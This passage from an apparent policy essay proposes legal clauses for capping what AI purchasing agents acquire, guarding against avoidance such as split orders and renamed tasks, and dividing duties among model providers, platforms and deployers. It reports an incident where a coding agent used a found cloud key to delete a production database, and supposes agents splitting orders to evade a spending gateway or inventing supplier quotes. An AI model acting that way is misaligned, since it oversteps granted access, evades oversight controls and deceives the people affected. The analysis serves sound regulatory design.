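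The compliance burden of such a regime looks modest. CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) estimates about 15 hours of paperwork a year for each of 776 respondents, though part of that estimate is hypothetical because nobody currently has to file the reports on related holdings.

Banks face a limit that adjusts to their size. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Large exposures* requires that what one counterparty or connected group owes a bank stay within 25% of the bank's core capital "at all times", or 15% when both are banks of global importance. Guarantees and other commitments count toward the limit even before any money moves. A bank can breach the limit without doing anything, for example if its capital falls, so the standard requires it to tell its supervisor immediately and fix the breach rapidly. An agent could also exceed its stock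 limit without doing anything wrong if a supplier delivered too many boxes.

The standard also suggests a proxy for influence. When a company earns at least half of its receipts from another, the standard treats this as a sign of dependence. If the manufacturer accounted for half of a small supplier's sales, the manufacturer's agent could probably dictate terms to the supplier.

Merger law pauses large acquisitions so that officials can examine them. The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) raised the main threshold for review to $133.9 million. The threshold began at $50 million, and the agency adjusts it every year in line with national output. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to the buyer's total holdings after the deal, so a small purchase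 can trigger review if the buyer already owns a lot.

### Attribution, delay and success

A deployer could object that nobody can separate what the agent acquired from what the people working with it acquired. If a buyer rents storage after reading the agent's forecast, the lease is arguably the result of both. Counting only what the agent can use, transfer or direct makes its acquisitions easier to prove, but misses those it merely recommended. The rule can also require courts to presume that anything obtained with the agent's login belongs in its inventory, since the deployer has the logs to show otherwise.

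Delayed effects are harder to cap. A marketplace subscription may be free for three months and then renew every year, and a supplier that expands to serve the agent may fail when the orders stop. The rule can count a contract's full cost when the agent accepts it, and require a second inventory some time after the agent stops. Neither step would catch the supplier's failure, which a court would have to consider afterwards, if at all.

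The most serious objection is that a cap on results penalises success. In the reinvestment example, the company and the agent together end the year with $18,000 under the $5,000 holdings cap, compared with $63,000 without it. But the agent can still make money under the cap. The profit goes to the company, and a person can give the agent $10,000 next month if the trade is going well. The company loses some growth while that person decides, but that seems acceptable if it means a person, rather than the agent, makes the decision.

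### An acquisitions clause for the purchasing agent

> 1. Before deployment, the deployer must list everything the agent controls. It must set maximums, based on what the task needs, for money and goods, computing, credentials, copies and helpers, and contractual commitments, and must record its reasons.
> 2. The agent controls anything it can use, transfer or direct, whoever owns it. Anything obtained with the agent's credentials counts unless the deployer shows that the agent does not control it.
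> 3. The agent's holdings must stay within every maximum at all times. A contract counts from acceptance, for its full term and every payment it requires, including automatic renewals.
> 4. Money the agent earns must go to an account it cannot use. Only a named officer may give the agent more money.
> 5. Before the agent acquires a kind of thing not on the list, it must notify a named employee and wait for approval.
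> 6. If holdings exceed a maximum, the deployer must block further acquisitions of that kind, tell the regulator immediately and correct the excess promptly. An excess that neither the agent nor the deployer caused is a breach only if the deployer fails to take these steps.
> 7. The deployer must record each supplier that earns half or more of its receipts from the deployer, where the deployer can reasonably find this out.
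> 8. The deployer must list everything the agent controls again when the agent stops, and once more 90 days later.

Under the original scope, which doesn't allow resale, the manufacturer's agent might need five logins, one each for stock records, the production schedule, price lists, orders and email. It could be limited to those five logins, one running copy, the server it runs on, 60 days' supply and contracts of up to 30 days.

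Suppose a supplier moves its price list to a marketplace that requires an account. The account would be the agent's sixth login, so the agent has to ask the head of purchasing, who can raise the maximum to six or have a buyer download the list. If the agent opens the account anyway, the confirmation email is evidence of a breach, even though the account was free and the agent never used it to buy anything.

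## Drafting against avoidance

Most of the clauses so far restrain an agent that does too much. They do less to restrain a deployer that looks for ways to follow their wording while still doing what they were meant to prevent. For example, if the purchasing agent needs a sixth login, the manufacturer could have a sister company's agent open the account and send over the prices. The manufacturer's agent would still have five logins, and its inventory would be in order.

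### Obeying the words

*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes "creative compliance", which means obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In one of its examples, British financial firms avoided national insurance, a payroll tax, by paying large bonuses in shares. When the government extended the tax to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, the firms switched to fine wine, which was easy to sell but not traded on such an exchange.

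Hiding an order from the company's gateway breaks the rule, but a company that splits the order can argue that it obeyed, and the regulator has to win that argument before it can impose a penalty.

A closely related practice is regulatory arbitrage, which the legal scholar Victor Fleischer defines in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010) as restructuring a deal to exploit a gap between its economic substance and its legal treatment. He identifies three kinds of gap.

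| Gap | Fleischer's example | Purchasing version |
|---|---|---|
| Two legal systems treat the same deal differently | A French planemaker and an American airline both claim tax deductions for the same leased plane | The agent runs from a country with no caps |
| One legal system treats equivalent deals differently | A foreign investor receives payments that mirror a share's dividends, and avoids the tax on dividends | Five small orders replace one large one |
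| The treatment changes over time | Heirs pay no US estate tax if the death falls in 2010 | The agent signs its contracts the week before the law takes effect |

Such gaps are common, but Fleischer lists legal, professional, ethical and political constraints on exploiting them, along with transaction costs, such as the expense of negotiating a more complicated deal. Some of these constraints are probably weaker for AI agents. An agent has no professional licence to lose, and it could split one purchase among five suppliers in a minute, where a human buyer might need an afternoon.

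### What happens around a threshold

In France, many labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found far more firms just below that size than just above it, and estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Other researchers found much less clustering in payroll records, so some firms may have misreported their size instead of staying small.

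If a law exempted agents that spend less than $50,000 a year, many deployers would report that their agents spent $49,000. The regulator should take the figure from payment records, not from the deployer's declaration. Duties that increase gradually with spending would also give deployers less reason to keep spending just below a threshold.

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some customers split their deposits. In 1988, a gambler named Waldemar Ratzlaf tried to pay a Nevada casino $100,000 in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report it, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. Splitting a transaction to avoid the report was already a crime, but in 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew it was illegal. Congress changed the law the same year so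 that prosecutors no longer had to prove this.

Volkswagen went further than creative compliance, using software that American law explicitly banned. The software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the diesel cars' pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and in 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three felonies. A deployer could similarly tighten its gateway for an inspection and loosen it afterwards. An inspector should therefore also examine records of ordinary working days, including every change to the gateway's settings.

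### When a precise rule is worth its cost

Drafters can respond to avoidance by writing more precise rules or by writing fewer rules. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that a rule typically costs more to create, while a standard costs more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

How often the law applies therefore matters a great deal. Let *F*<sub>r</sub> and *F*<sub>s</sub> be the costs of writing a rule and a standard, and *c*<sub>r</sub> and *c*<sub>s</sub> the costs of applying each once. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of applications, *n*, is large enough:

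$$n > \frac{F_r - F_s}{c_s - c_r}$$

Suppose a rule on order values costs $500,000 to write and $10 each time it is applied, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $810 each time. The rule is cheaper overall after 500 applications. If 1,000 deployers each place 30 orders a month, they reach 500 orders in about half a day. But if a particular scheme for routing purchases through affiliates comes up ten times a year, a rule against it with the same costs would take 50 years to become cheaper than the standard.

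This calculation leaves out people who redesign their conduct to fit the rule. In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the criminologist John Braithwaite agrees that rules give more certainty when the conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake. When it is complex, changing and lucrative, he thinks principles can be more certain, because people use each new rule to build the next avoidance scheme, and exceptions accumulate until nobody can predict how they fit together. He prefers binding principles illustrated by non-binding rules.

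His evidence includes a comparison of nursing home inspectors. Those in Australia, who applied 31 broad standards, were more consistent than those in the United States, who had more than 500 specific ones. No inspector could check 500 standards properly, so different inspectors concentrated on different ones. This evidence doesn't apply well to a payment system, which can check 500 fields on every order. It is more relevant to an auditor who has to decide whether a group of companies has divided up one job.

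### Computing thresholds

The best-known thresholds in AI law concern training compute, and developers can get around those too. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a threshold that *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists as in force. The US government had a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

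California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, also uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws as well (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Congress may override all three. A House draft from June would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would override state AI laws and put AI companies under a duty of care (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A duty of care is a broad standard, so the federal approach could differ considerably from a threshold.

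Part of the argument for these thresholds is that they burden only the companies that carry out frontier training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can do this, and only once or twice a year.

Critics reply that a developer can build a highly capable model without crossing the compute threshold. Ansari cites four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more computing power when the model runs. The last method might reduce the training needed for a given capability from 10<sup>26</sup> operations to 10<sup>24</sup>.

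A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold set at ten times the largest existing run would cover nobody at first but the whole frontier less than two years later. The threshold also relies on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

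The EU has a partial remedy. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose such a risk. Officials can therefore apply the threshold to most cases with little effort and override it when it gives the wrong result. A purchasing rule needs a similar override.

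### Four ways around the purchasing clauses

| What the deployer does | What fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a $20,000 box-making machine as five $4,000 orders | The $5,000 maximum order value | Count the parts of one item or project as one order |
| Divides one job among four affiliates' agents | The $40,000 cap, which covers one deployer | Add together agents under common control that serve a common purpose |
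| Gives the job a new task name each month | The 90-day term and the running totals, which attach to a task | Define a task by what it obtains |
| Runs the agent through a company abroad | Every clause, because none specifies where it applies | Apply the rule wherever the agent runs, if it buys for a local business |

The manufacturer's task scope forbids buying equipment, so its gateway would reject the machine. Another deployer's scope might allow equipment. The $10,000 monthly cap on payments to one supplier would then block the third order in a month, but the agent could spread the five orders over three months.

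EU procurement rules already forbid a public body to split a purchase so that it falls below the threshold for competitive bidding, unless there are objective reasons. The exception matters because a factory may have a good reason to buy one conveyor now and another next spring.

Dividing the job among four affiliates gives the group four caps, or $160,000 every 30 days, although each company obeys its own limit.

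Renaming the task is an even easier way to avoid the limits. The agent can spend $40,000 on "Packaging April" on 30 April and another $40,000 on "Box supply May" the next day. No task lasts 90 days, so nobody has to argue for renewal. Relabelling has worked before, as when Tesla's Level 2 classification kept its cars outside California's reporting rules. Closing this gap also gives a deployer's lawyers less reason to prefer a very broad scope modelled on the old objects clauses, as they otherwise might. If one task covers everything the company buys, all of that spending counts towards one cap.

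Moving abroad is harder to prevent. Fleischer describes a 2004 US law aimed at companies that reincorporated in tax havens. The law treated the new company as American if 80% of its ownership stayed the same, so bankers began pitching deals that would sell 21% to a private equity fund. A drafter should therefore avoid relying on where a company is registered. The EU AI Act covers deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, and a purchasing rule could similarly cover any agent that buys for a factory in the country. Even if the supplier and bank are also abroad, the regulator can still act against the factory.

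### Adding up the orders

The aggregation rule adds related orders together before comparing them with a limit. For a period cap, the total on day *d* is:

$$T(d) = \sum_{j \,:\, d-30 \,<\, t_j \,\le\, d} v_j$$

Here *v*<sub>j</sub> is the value of order *j* and *t*<sub>j</sub> is the day the agent placed it. The sum covers every order placed under common control for the same purpose. Suppose the manufacturer and two affiliates, A and B, all have agents buying boxes for the same factory in $4,000 orders.

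| Day | Agent | New orders | Total if all pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Manufacturer's | $12,000 | $12,000 | All pass |
| 20 | A's | $16,000 | $28,000 | All pass |
| 28 | B's | $8,000 | $36,000 | All pass |
| 33 | Manufacturer's | $8,000 | $44,000 | One order passes, one doesn't |
| 36 | Manufacturer's | $8,000 | $36,000 | All pass |

By day 36, the orders from day 5 have dropped out of the 30-day window, so the agent can buy again. Without aggregation, no company's total would exceed $20,000, and the gateway would never reject anything.

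A gateway can apply this rule only if it has access to the affiliates' orders. The group could keep one shared ledger or pay for the whole job from one account. It could also divide the cap in advance, for example into $20,000 for the manufacturer and $10,000 for each affiliate. The companies then wouldn't need to share data, but one may use up its share while another has money left.

A 30-day window would miss the $20,000 machine if its five orders were placed 31 days apart, because no two would fall within the same 30-day period. The orders would take 124 days, so a 12-month window would catch them. But if the same window applied to ordinary supplies, a factory that bought $400 of tape every week would exceed a $5,000 order limit in its thirteenth week. The long window should cover only the parts of a single item or project, and recurring supplies should count towards the period cap.

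Lawyers would try hardest to get around the phrase "common control." British company law once defined a subsidiary partly by who owned more than half its equity and partly by who controlled the composition of its board. McBarnet describes how companies kept debts out of their group accounts with an "orphan subsidiary" that met neither test. A company and its bank each held half the shares and appointed half the directors, but the directors appointed by the company had two votes each. Parliament replaced the definition with a broader one based on actual control. Companies responded with 50-50 joint ventures, in which supposedly neither side had control.

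A drafter can guard against both devices. The definition of control should include any power to direct an agent's goal, money or permissions, whatever the share structure. A joint venture should count in full towards each owner's total, so that a deadlock between the owners tightens the limit.

### Catching the schemes nobody listed

Adding orders together catches split purchases whatever the reason for the split. A separate offence can cover people who split orders to avoid the limit, as American law does for cash deposits. Proving that purpose may be easier with agents than with cash, because the instructions are in writing. An instruction to "keep every invoice below $5,000" isn't proof by itself, but it would be hard to explain if the purchase of one machine had been split into five invoices.

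An agent may split an order to get under a spending limit without anyone suggesting it. If a company tells its agent to buy a $20,000 machine and the gateway rejects the order, a capable agent may try five smaller ones. Software can't commit a crime, and its deployer may not have known about the split. The deployer should therefore be in breach whenever the combined orders exceed the limit, while the criminal offence should apply only to people who arrange a split or knowingly let it continue.

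Tax law offers a general anti-avoidance rule for schemes that no specific clause covers. The UK's rule, adopted in 2013, applies when a main purpose of an arrangement was to obtain a tax advantage and the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". This wording protects a taxpayer if reasonable people could disagree about whether the arrangement was reasonable. The tax authority must also consult an independent panel before it uses the rule. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel found against a company that had rewarded its people in gold bullion, so the rule can cover later versions of the fine-wine bonus.

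General powers also have weaknesses. In the UK's *Ramsay* case, judges looked past the legal form of a scheme that created an artificial tax loss, noting that it had no business purpose and was "all over by lunch". McBarnet found that later schemes had gaps between the steps and a business purpose carefully recorded in the minutes. An agent can write a plausible business reason for every order in seconds, so an auditor should give that reason little weight and compare the order with the stock records.

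Regulators may also hesitate to use such powers. From 1991, a British panel could challenge company accounts that followed the detailed rules but didn't give a "true and fair view". Ten years later, it had never used the power against creative compliance. McBarnet suggests that an agency that uses such a power risks losing in court and encouraging imitators. An unused power may still deter people who don't know how far it extends, though probably not forever.

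The remaining repair is to pair a broad duty with a safe harbour, a set of precise steps that protects whoever follows them. This fits Kaplow's cost comparison because the safe harbour covers thousands of routine orders and the duty covers the rare scheme. It is also close to what Braithwaite recommends. The protection can't be absolute, though, because people could then exploit the wording of the safe harbour too.

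### The combined wording

> 1. For every limit, the deployer must add together all agents, accounts and orders that serve a common purpose under common control. Parts of one item or project ordered within 12 months count as one order, unless the deployer had an objective reason to buy them separately.
> 2. A person controls an agent if they can direct its goal, money or permissions, alone or jointly. Each joint controller must count the agent's orders in full.
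> 3. Two tasks are the same task if they obtain substantially the same things for the same business, whatever their names, unless at least 12 months separate them.
> 4. This rule applies wherever the agent runs, if it buys for a business that operates in this country.
> 5. No person may divide, rename or relocate a deployment to avoid a limit, or knowingly allow an agent to do so.
> 6. An arrangement that avoids a limit is a breach if avoiding the limit was a main purpose and nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable way to do the task.
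> 7. The regulator must presume that a deployer has complied if it based its limits on the task's needs, enforced them through a gateway and kept a complete record of related orders. The presumption does not apply if the regulator proves a breach of paragraph 5 or 6.

The third paragraph prevents the manufacturer from avoiding the limits by following "Packaging April" with "Box supply May". The manufacturer can still run a separate agent, with its own scope and cap, to buy office furniture.

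### What these clauses cost honest firms

Honest companies often place similar orders. Suppose software compares 10,000 pairs of orders a year, of which 100 are deliberate splits. If it catches 90% of the splits and wrongly flags 5% of the honest pairs, it produces 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones. About 85% of the warnings would concern honest purchases, so a warning should prompt a person to ask about the orders rather than automatically count as a breach.

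The American law against splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting requirements shows that an anti-avoidance rule can harm people it wasn't meant to target. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that 91% of the splitting cases it sampled involved money from legal sources. Some of the owners ran small cash businesses, and the tax authority had seized their money before questioning them. Congress has since restricted these seizures.

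A large group would also have to determine which of its subsidiaries' agents serve a common purpose. For a group with 30 factories that each buy their own boxes, the answer should usually be none. The law could let such a group record that finding once a year and aggregate only the jobs its factories share. A group that centralises its purchasing would have more work, but it presumably has a central ledger already.

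Vagueness is the more serious objection. People should be able to find out what the law forbids before they act, and the sixth paragraph can't fully guarantee that. Opponents of the UK's tougher approach to tax avoidance complained of uncertainty, retrospective application and arbitrary power. Similar complaints about vagueness contributed to a nine-year delay in a British accounting standard on reporting the substance of transactions. A UK government review also lists limiting regulators' discretion as a strength of precise rules. Yet *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* argues that anti-abuse rules may be essential to public trust in a tax system, because people comply less willingly when others seem to escape.

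A drafter can limit the unfairness by applying criminal liability only to people who knowingly break the fifth paragraph, and not to anyone who breaks the sixth. The regulator could also answer questions in advance. If the manufacturer asked whether it might buy two conveyors six months apart, a quick written answer would help more than another page of definitions. But McBarnet found that tax advisers studied official rulings to learn how far their next scheme could go. The regulator should therefore answer only about named deployments, based on the full facts, and refuse requests to approve hypothetical ones.

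## Dividing duties among model providers, platforms and deployers

Nearly every clause so far puts the duty on the manufacturer. But the manufacturer didn't train the model, may not run the software that carries out the model's tool calls, and can't make a bank refuse a payment. If the purchasing agent exceeds its budget because the agent platform ignored a limit, fining the manufacturer gives the platform little reason to fix the fault.

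### What each party can see and stop

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and outputs | Whether the factory needs the boxes | Model access for an account |
| Agent platform | Tool calls and their results | Agents on other platforms | A tool call, a helper or a scheduled job |
| Payment provider | Payee, amount and date | Stock levels and unpaid orders | A payment |
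| Deployer | The purpose, the stock records and the contracts | How the model works inside | The whole deployment |

This applies when the manufacturer rents each service from a different company. If the manufacturer instead downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the model provider cannot see or stop anything the agent does.

The text of an action isn't always enough to judge it. To recognise that an agent has invented a supplier's quote in an email, someone has to compare the email with the quotes that suppliers sent. The model provider processes the email and perhaps some of the quotes, but only the deployer is sure to have all the quotes.

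### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This principle determines who should be responsible for some of the purchasing limits. A bank can reject a $7,000 payment with the kind of check it already runs, whereas a model provider would have to reconstruct the company's accounts. The manufacturer should be responsible for the maximum stock level because nobody else knows how many boxes the factory uses.

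The invented quotes are harder. Suppose they cost the suppliers of each deployer $1,000 a year on average. The model provider could spend $2 million a year on extra training and prevent 80% of the harm. Alternatively, each deployer could spend $300 a year on fixed quote forms and prevent 95%. With *n* deployers, the yearly cost of each option, including the harm that remains, is:

$$\text{provider acts: } 2{,}000{,}000 + 200n \qquad \text{deployers act: } 300n + 50n = 350n$$

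The forms and the training cost the same at about 13,300 deployers. With 5,000 deployers, the forms are cheaper ($1.75 million against $3 million). With 50,000, the training is cheaper ($12 million against $17.5 million). Who should hold the duty therefore depends on how many deployers use the model, and a regulator won't know any of these figures accurately.

Several parties may be able to prevent the same harm easily. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April at PocketOS, a small maker of software for car rental firms. A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a problem with its credentials. It found a key to the company's cloud account in an unrelated file and used the key to delete the storage volume that held the production database.

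PocketOS could have stored the key where the agent couldn't access it. The cloud provider could have required confirmation before deleting a volume, Cursor could have blocked the command, and Anthropic could have trained the model not to use keys it happens to find. None of these precautions seems expensive. If the law had required only the cheapest one, the other three companies would have had less reason to take theirs.

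In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff revised the test to ask who was best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. This version tends to place liability on the party with the relevant knowledge, but at PocketOS that knowledge was split too. The company knew what the database was worth, and Anthropic knew more about how its model behaved when blocked.

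### Singapore's six roles

IMDA's framework divides the parties involved with an agent into model developers, platform providers, system providers, tooling providers, deployers and end users. System providers build finished agents, and tooling providers supply the connections to other software. Earlier versions of the framework didn't separate platform providers from system providers. The distinction is useful when one company hosts a purchasing agent and another wrote its instructions and chose its tools, because the host can block a tool call but may not know that the instructions don't specify when the agent should stop.

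The framework keeps the deployer accountable for what the agent does and leaves the rest to contracts. It advises deployers to agree on security, performance guarantees and data protection with their vendors, and to reconsider the deployment if the contract leaves gaps. Deployers should also ask for logs of tool calls. If a vendor can't supply them, the deployer can build its own logging or give the agent less to do. A manufacturer with 200 employees probably can't change a vendor's terms, though it can decline them.

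IMDA also recommends dividing duties inside the company. PwC Singapore, for example, makes its in-house AI team responsible for monitoring changes to the model behind a report-drafting system, so that the people who use the reports don't have to. The manufacturer has no such team, so the company that changes the model should have to announce the change, since it already knows about it and can tell every customer at once.

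### When a deployer becomes a provider in the EU

The EU AI Act divides most duties for high-risk systems between providers and deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and takes on the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes its purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

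If the manufacturer's personnel department told the purchasing agent to rank job applicants, the manufacturer would take on a provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation, because recruitment is a high-risk use. This would apply even though the software hadn't changed. The original provider would have to give the manufacturer information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many vendors will presumably add this prohibition to their terms.

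Moving duties this way makes sense because the manufacturer alone decided on the new use, but it now has to document a system built on a model it can't inspect. The duties also move only if the new use makes the system high-risk. Article 25 wouldn't move any duties if the manufacturer told the agent to trade surplus boxes for profit, even though that is a far more ambitious task.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, including oversight and log-keeping, and takes account of what the deployer can control. For instance, a deployer must ensure that input data are relevant, but only to the extent that it controls the data. The deployer must also tell the provider about serious incidents, so the provider can fix a fault for all its customers after one of them finds it.

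The EU has since settled the dates that were only proposed in November 2025. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act to 2 December 2027. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on what counts as a substantial modification. The definition of substantial modification matters a great deal for agents because their owners may change a tool or a model every few weeks.

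### Registration and loyalty in the AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists no other sponsor and shows that it was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill appears to still be pending there.

The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on large online platforms. "Platform" here means a site the agent visits that has more than 50 million US customers, not the agent platform that runs it. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent could use the site's interface for agents. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, and would then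 have 180 days to evaluate each registration.

A registered agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records. The sponsor's summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), refers to a "duty of loyalty". That duty would cover the purchase by Desai and Riedl's agent of a record player from the more expensive shop, if the agent's provider earned a commission on the sale.

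The draft assigns these duties to the agent, although software can't hold a duty or pay a fine. The agent's provider must take "reasonable measures" to make it comply. The consequences of a single violation are unclear. One provision lets the FTC deregister a provider whose agent has violated a duty, while another attributes violations to the provider when they form "a pattern or practice". A drafter can avoid both problems by assigning every duty to a company and stating whether one violation is enough to hold that company responsible.

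The bill would do little to limit the purchasing agent's ambition. A specialist cardboard supplier's website is far too small to count as a large platform, and an agent that hoards boxes or lies to a supplier to get a discount may still be entirely loyal to the manufacturer. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the introduced version also doesn't settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authority.

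### Who pays after the harm

Liability law can make a company pay for harm even if no regulator gave it a specific duty. In the EU, the main recent change to this law is the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive applies to products that reach the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

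The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product. A company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, and must compensate people harmed by a defect even if it wasn't at fault. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the harm can be physical injury, psychological harm or the loss of non-professional data, but not lost money. The purchasing company therefore couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of a five-year contract. The company couldn't claim in any case, because the directive only covers damage suffered by natural persons.

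The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove fault, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring back AI liability rules.

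California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). If the purchasing agent deceived a supplier, neither the manufacturer nor the model developer could defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. They could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else, including the other company, was partly at fault. The supplier would still have to prove its claim.

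Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. The laws above support that view for business losses, since the EU directive doesn't cover such losses, AB 316 doesn't create a new claim, and a supplier usually has no contract with the developer. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also thinks US law needs changing.

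American proposals differ mainly in how much a claimant would have to prove. In the purchasing example, strict liability would make the developer pay if a defect in its model caused the deception. Under a negligence standard, the developer would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping sensible tests. Under a recklessness standard, the claimant would have to prove more, such as that the developer knew about a serious risk and ignored it.

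Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley announced plans for a bill that would make AI firms liable for recklessly designing an agent and users liable for recklessly deploying one. Without a new law, plaintiffs would probably have to show negligence, because courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on makers of technology they consider useful, as law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

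OpenAI responded to the Senate hearing by saying it was working with Congress on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but it didn't say who should pay. Developers can make a stronger case for limiting their liability, because they sell the same model to thousands of businesses, don't choose the agent's task or spending limits, and often can't tell which requests belong to the same job. A developer that had to pay for every bad purchase would charge careful deployers for the mistakes of careless ones.

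Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of being sued may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If a developer tests its model for deception, a plaintiff could later use the results against it. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone isn't enough and that governments need to regulate frontier AI in advance. A legal duty to run the tests and publish the results would fit this argument, since a developer couldn't protect itself by not testing.

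### Primary and backup duties for the purchasing agent

Each limit needs one party that must make sure it works and another that must catch some of the failures. The deployer still chooses the numerical values in each limit.

| Limit | Primary duty holder | Backup | What the backup must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task scope | Deployer | Agent platform | Refuse to start an agent if a field is empty |
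| Approval points | Deployer | Agent platform | Hold the tool call until a named person approves it |
| Running time, tool calls and helpers | Agent platform | Deployer | Compare the usage log with the budget |
| Tokens | Agent platform | Model provider | Cap the tokens available to the account |
| Order value and total orders | Deployer, through the gateway | Payment provider | Refuse payments above the caps |
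| Payments | Payment provider | Deployer | Check the account every working day |
| Maximum stock | Deployer | Outside auditor | Compare orders with warehouse records |
| Stopping | Agent platform | Model provider | Suspend the agent's access to the model |
| Logins, contracts and other acquisitions | Deployer | Agent platform | Report the logins and copies it can see |
| False statements to suppliers | Deployer | Model provider | Test the model for deception and publish the results |
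| Related agents and orders | Every company that controls the agents | Agent platform | Flag agents with a common controller |

A primary duty holder is in breach if the limit fails, but a backup duty holder is in breach only if it skipped its own check. A bank acting as a backup would therefore not be fined if it did its check and the manufacturer still ordered too many boxes on credit. Without this distinction, each company could assume that another was responsible, or every company could pay for the same full set of controls.

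The last column also limits what the law requires of model providers. A provider can test whether a model lies, though nobody can promise that it never will. This limit applies even when the earlier calculation favours extra training, because a regulator can verify a published test more easily than it can judge whether $2 million of training was enough.

A backup check helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first check. If the gateway misses one excessive order in 100 and the payment provider misses one in 50, only one in 5,000 gets past both, provided that the errors are independent and the company pays when it orders. If the payment provider copied its running total from the gateway, a wrong total would make both checks fail.

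### When the deployer builds its own agent

If the manufacturer downloads an open model, writes its own agent and runs everything on its own servers, it becomes the deployer, the system provider and the agent platform, and most of the backups in the table no longer apply. In the EU, the definition of a provider in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* includes a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, so a manufacturer that builds its own high-risk agent has the duties of both provider and deployer.

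The draft AI AGENT Act also counts a user that runs an agent for itself as a provider. Such a user would have to register and owe itself a duty of loyalty, which is pointless. The duties that still matter protect other people, such as a supplier who receives a false quote.

Combining roles shouldn't reduce the number of independent checks. A clause could read:

> No party may be both the primary duty holder and the backup for the same limit. A deployer that performs a backup's role must appoint an independent person to carry out the backup's check.

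A small company could pay an accountant or a security firm to do this. The independent payment account costs little extra because a bank already runs it. Giving an outsider the power to end the agent's processes costs more and creates a new security risk. For an agent with low spending caps, the regulator could accept an employee outside the purchasing team instead.

### When an agent hires another firm's agent

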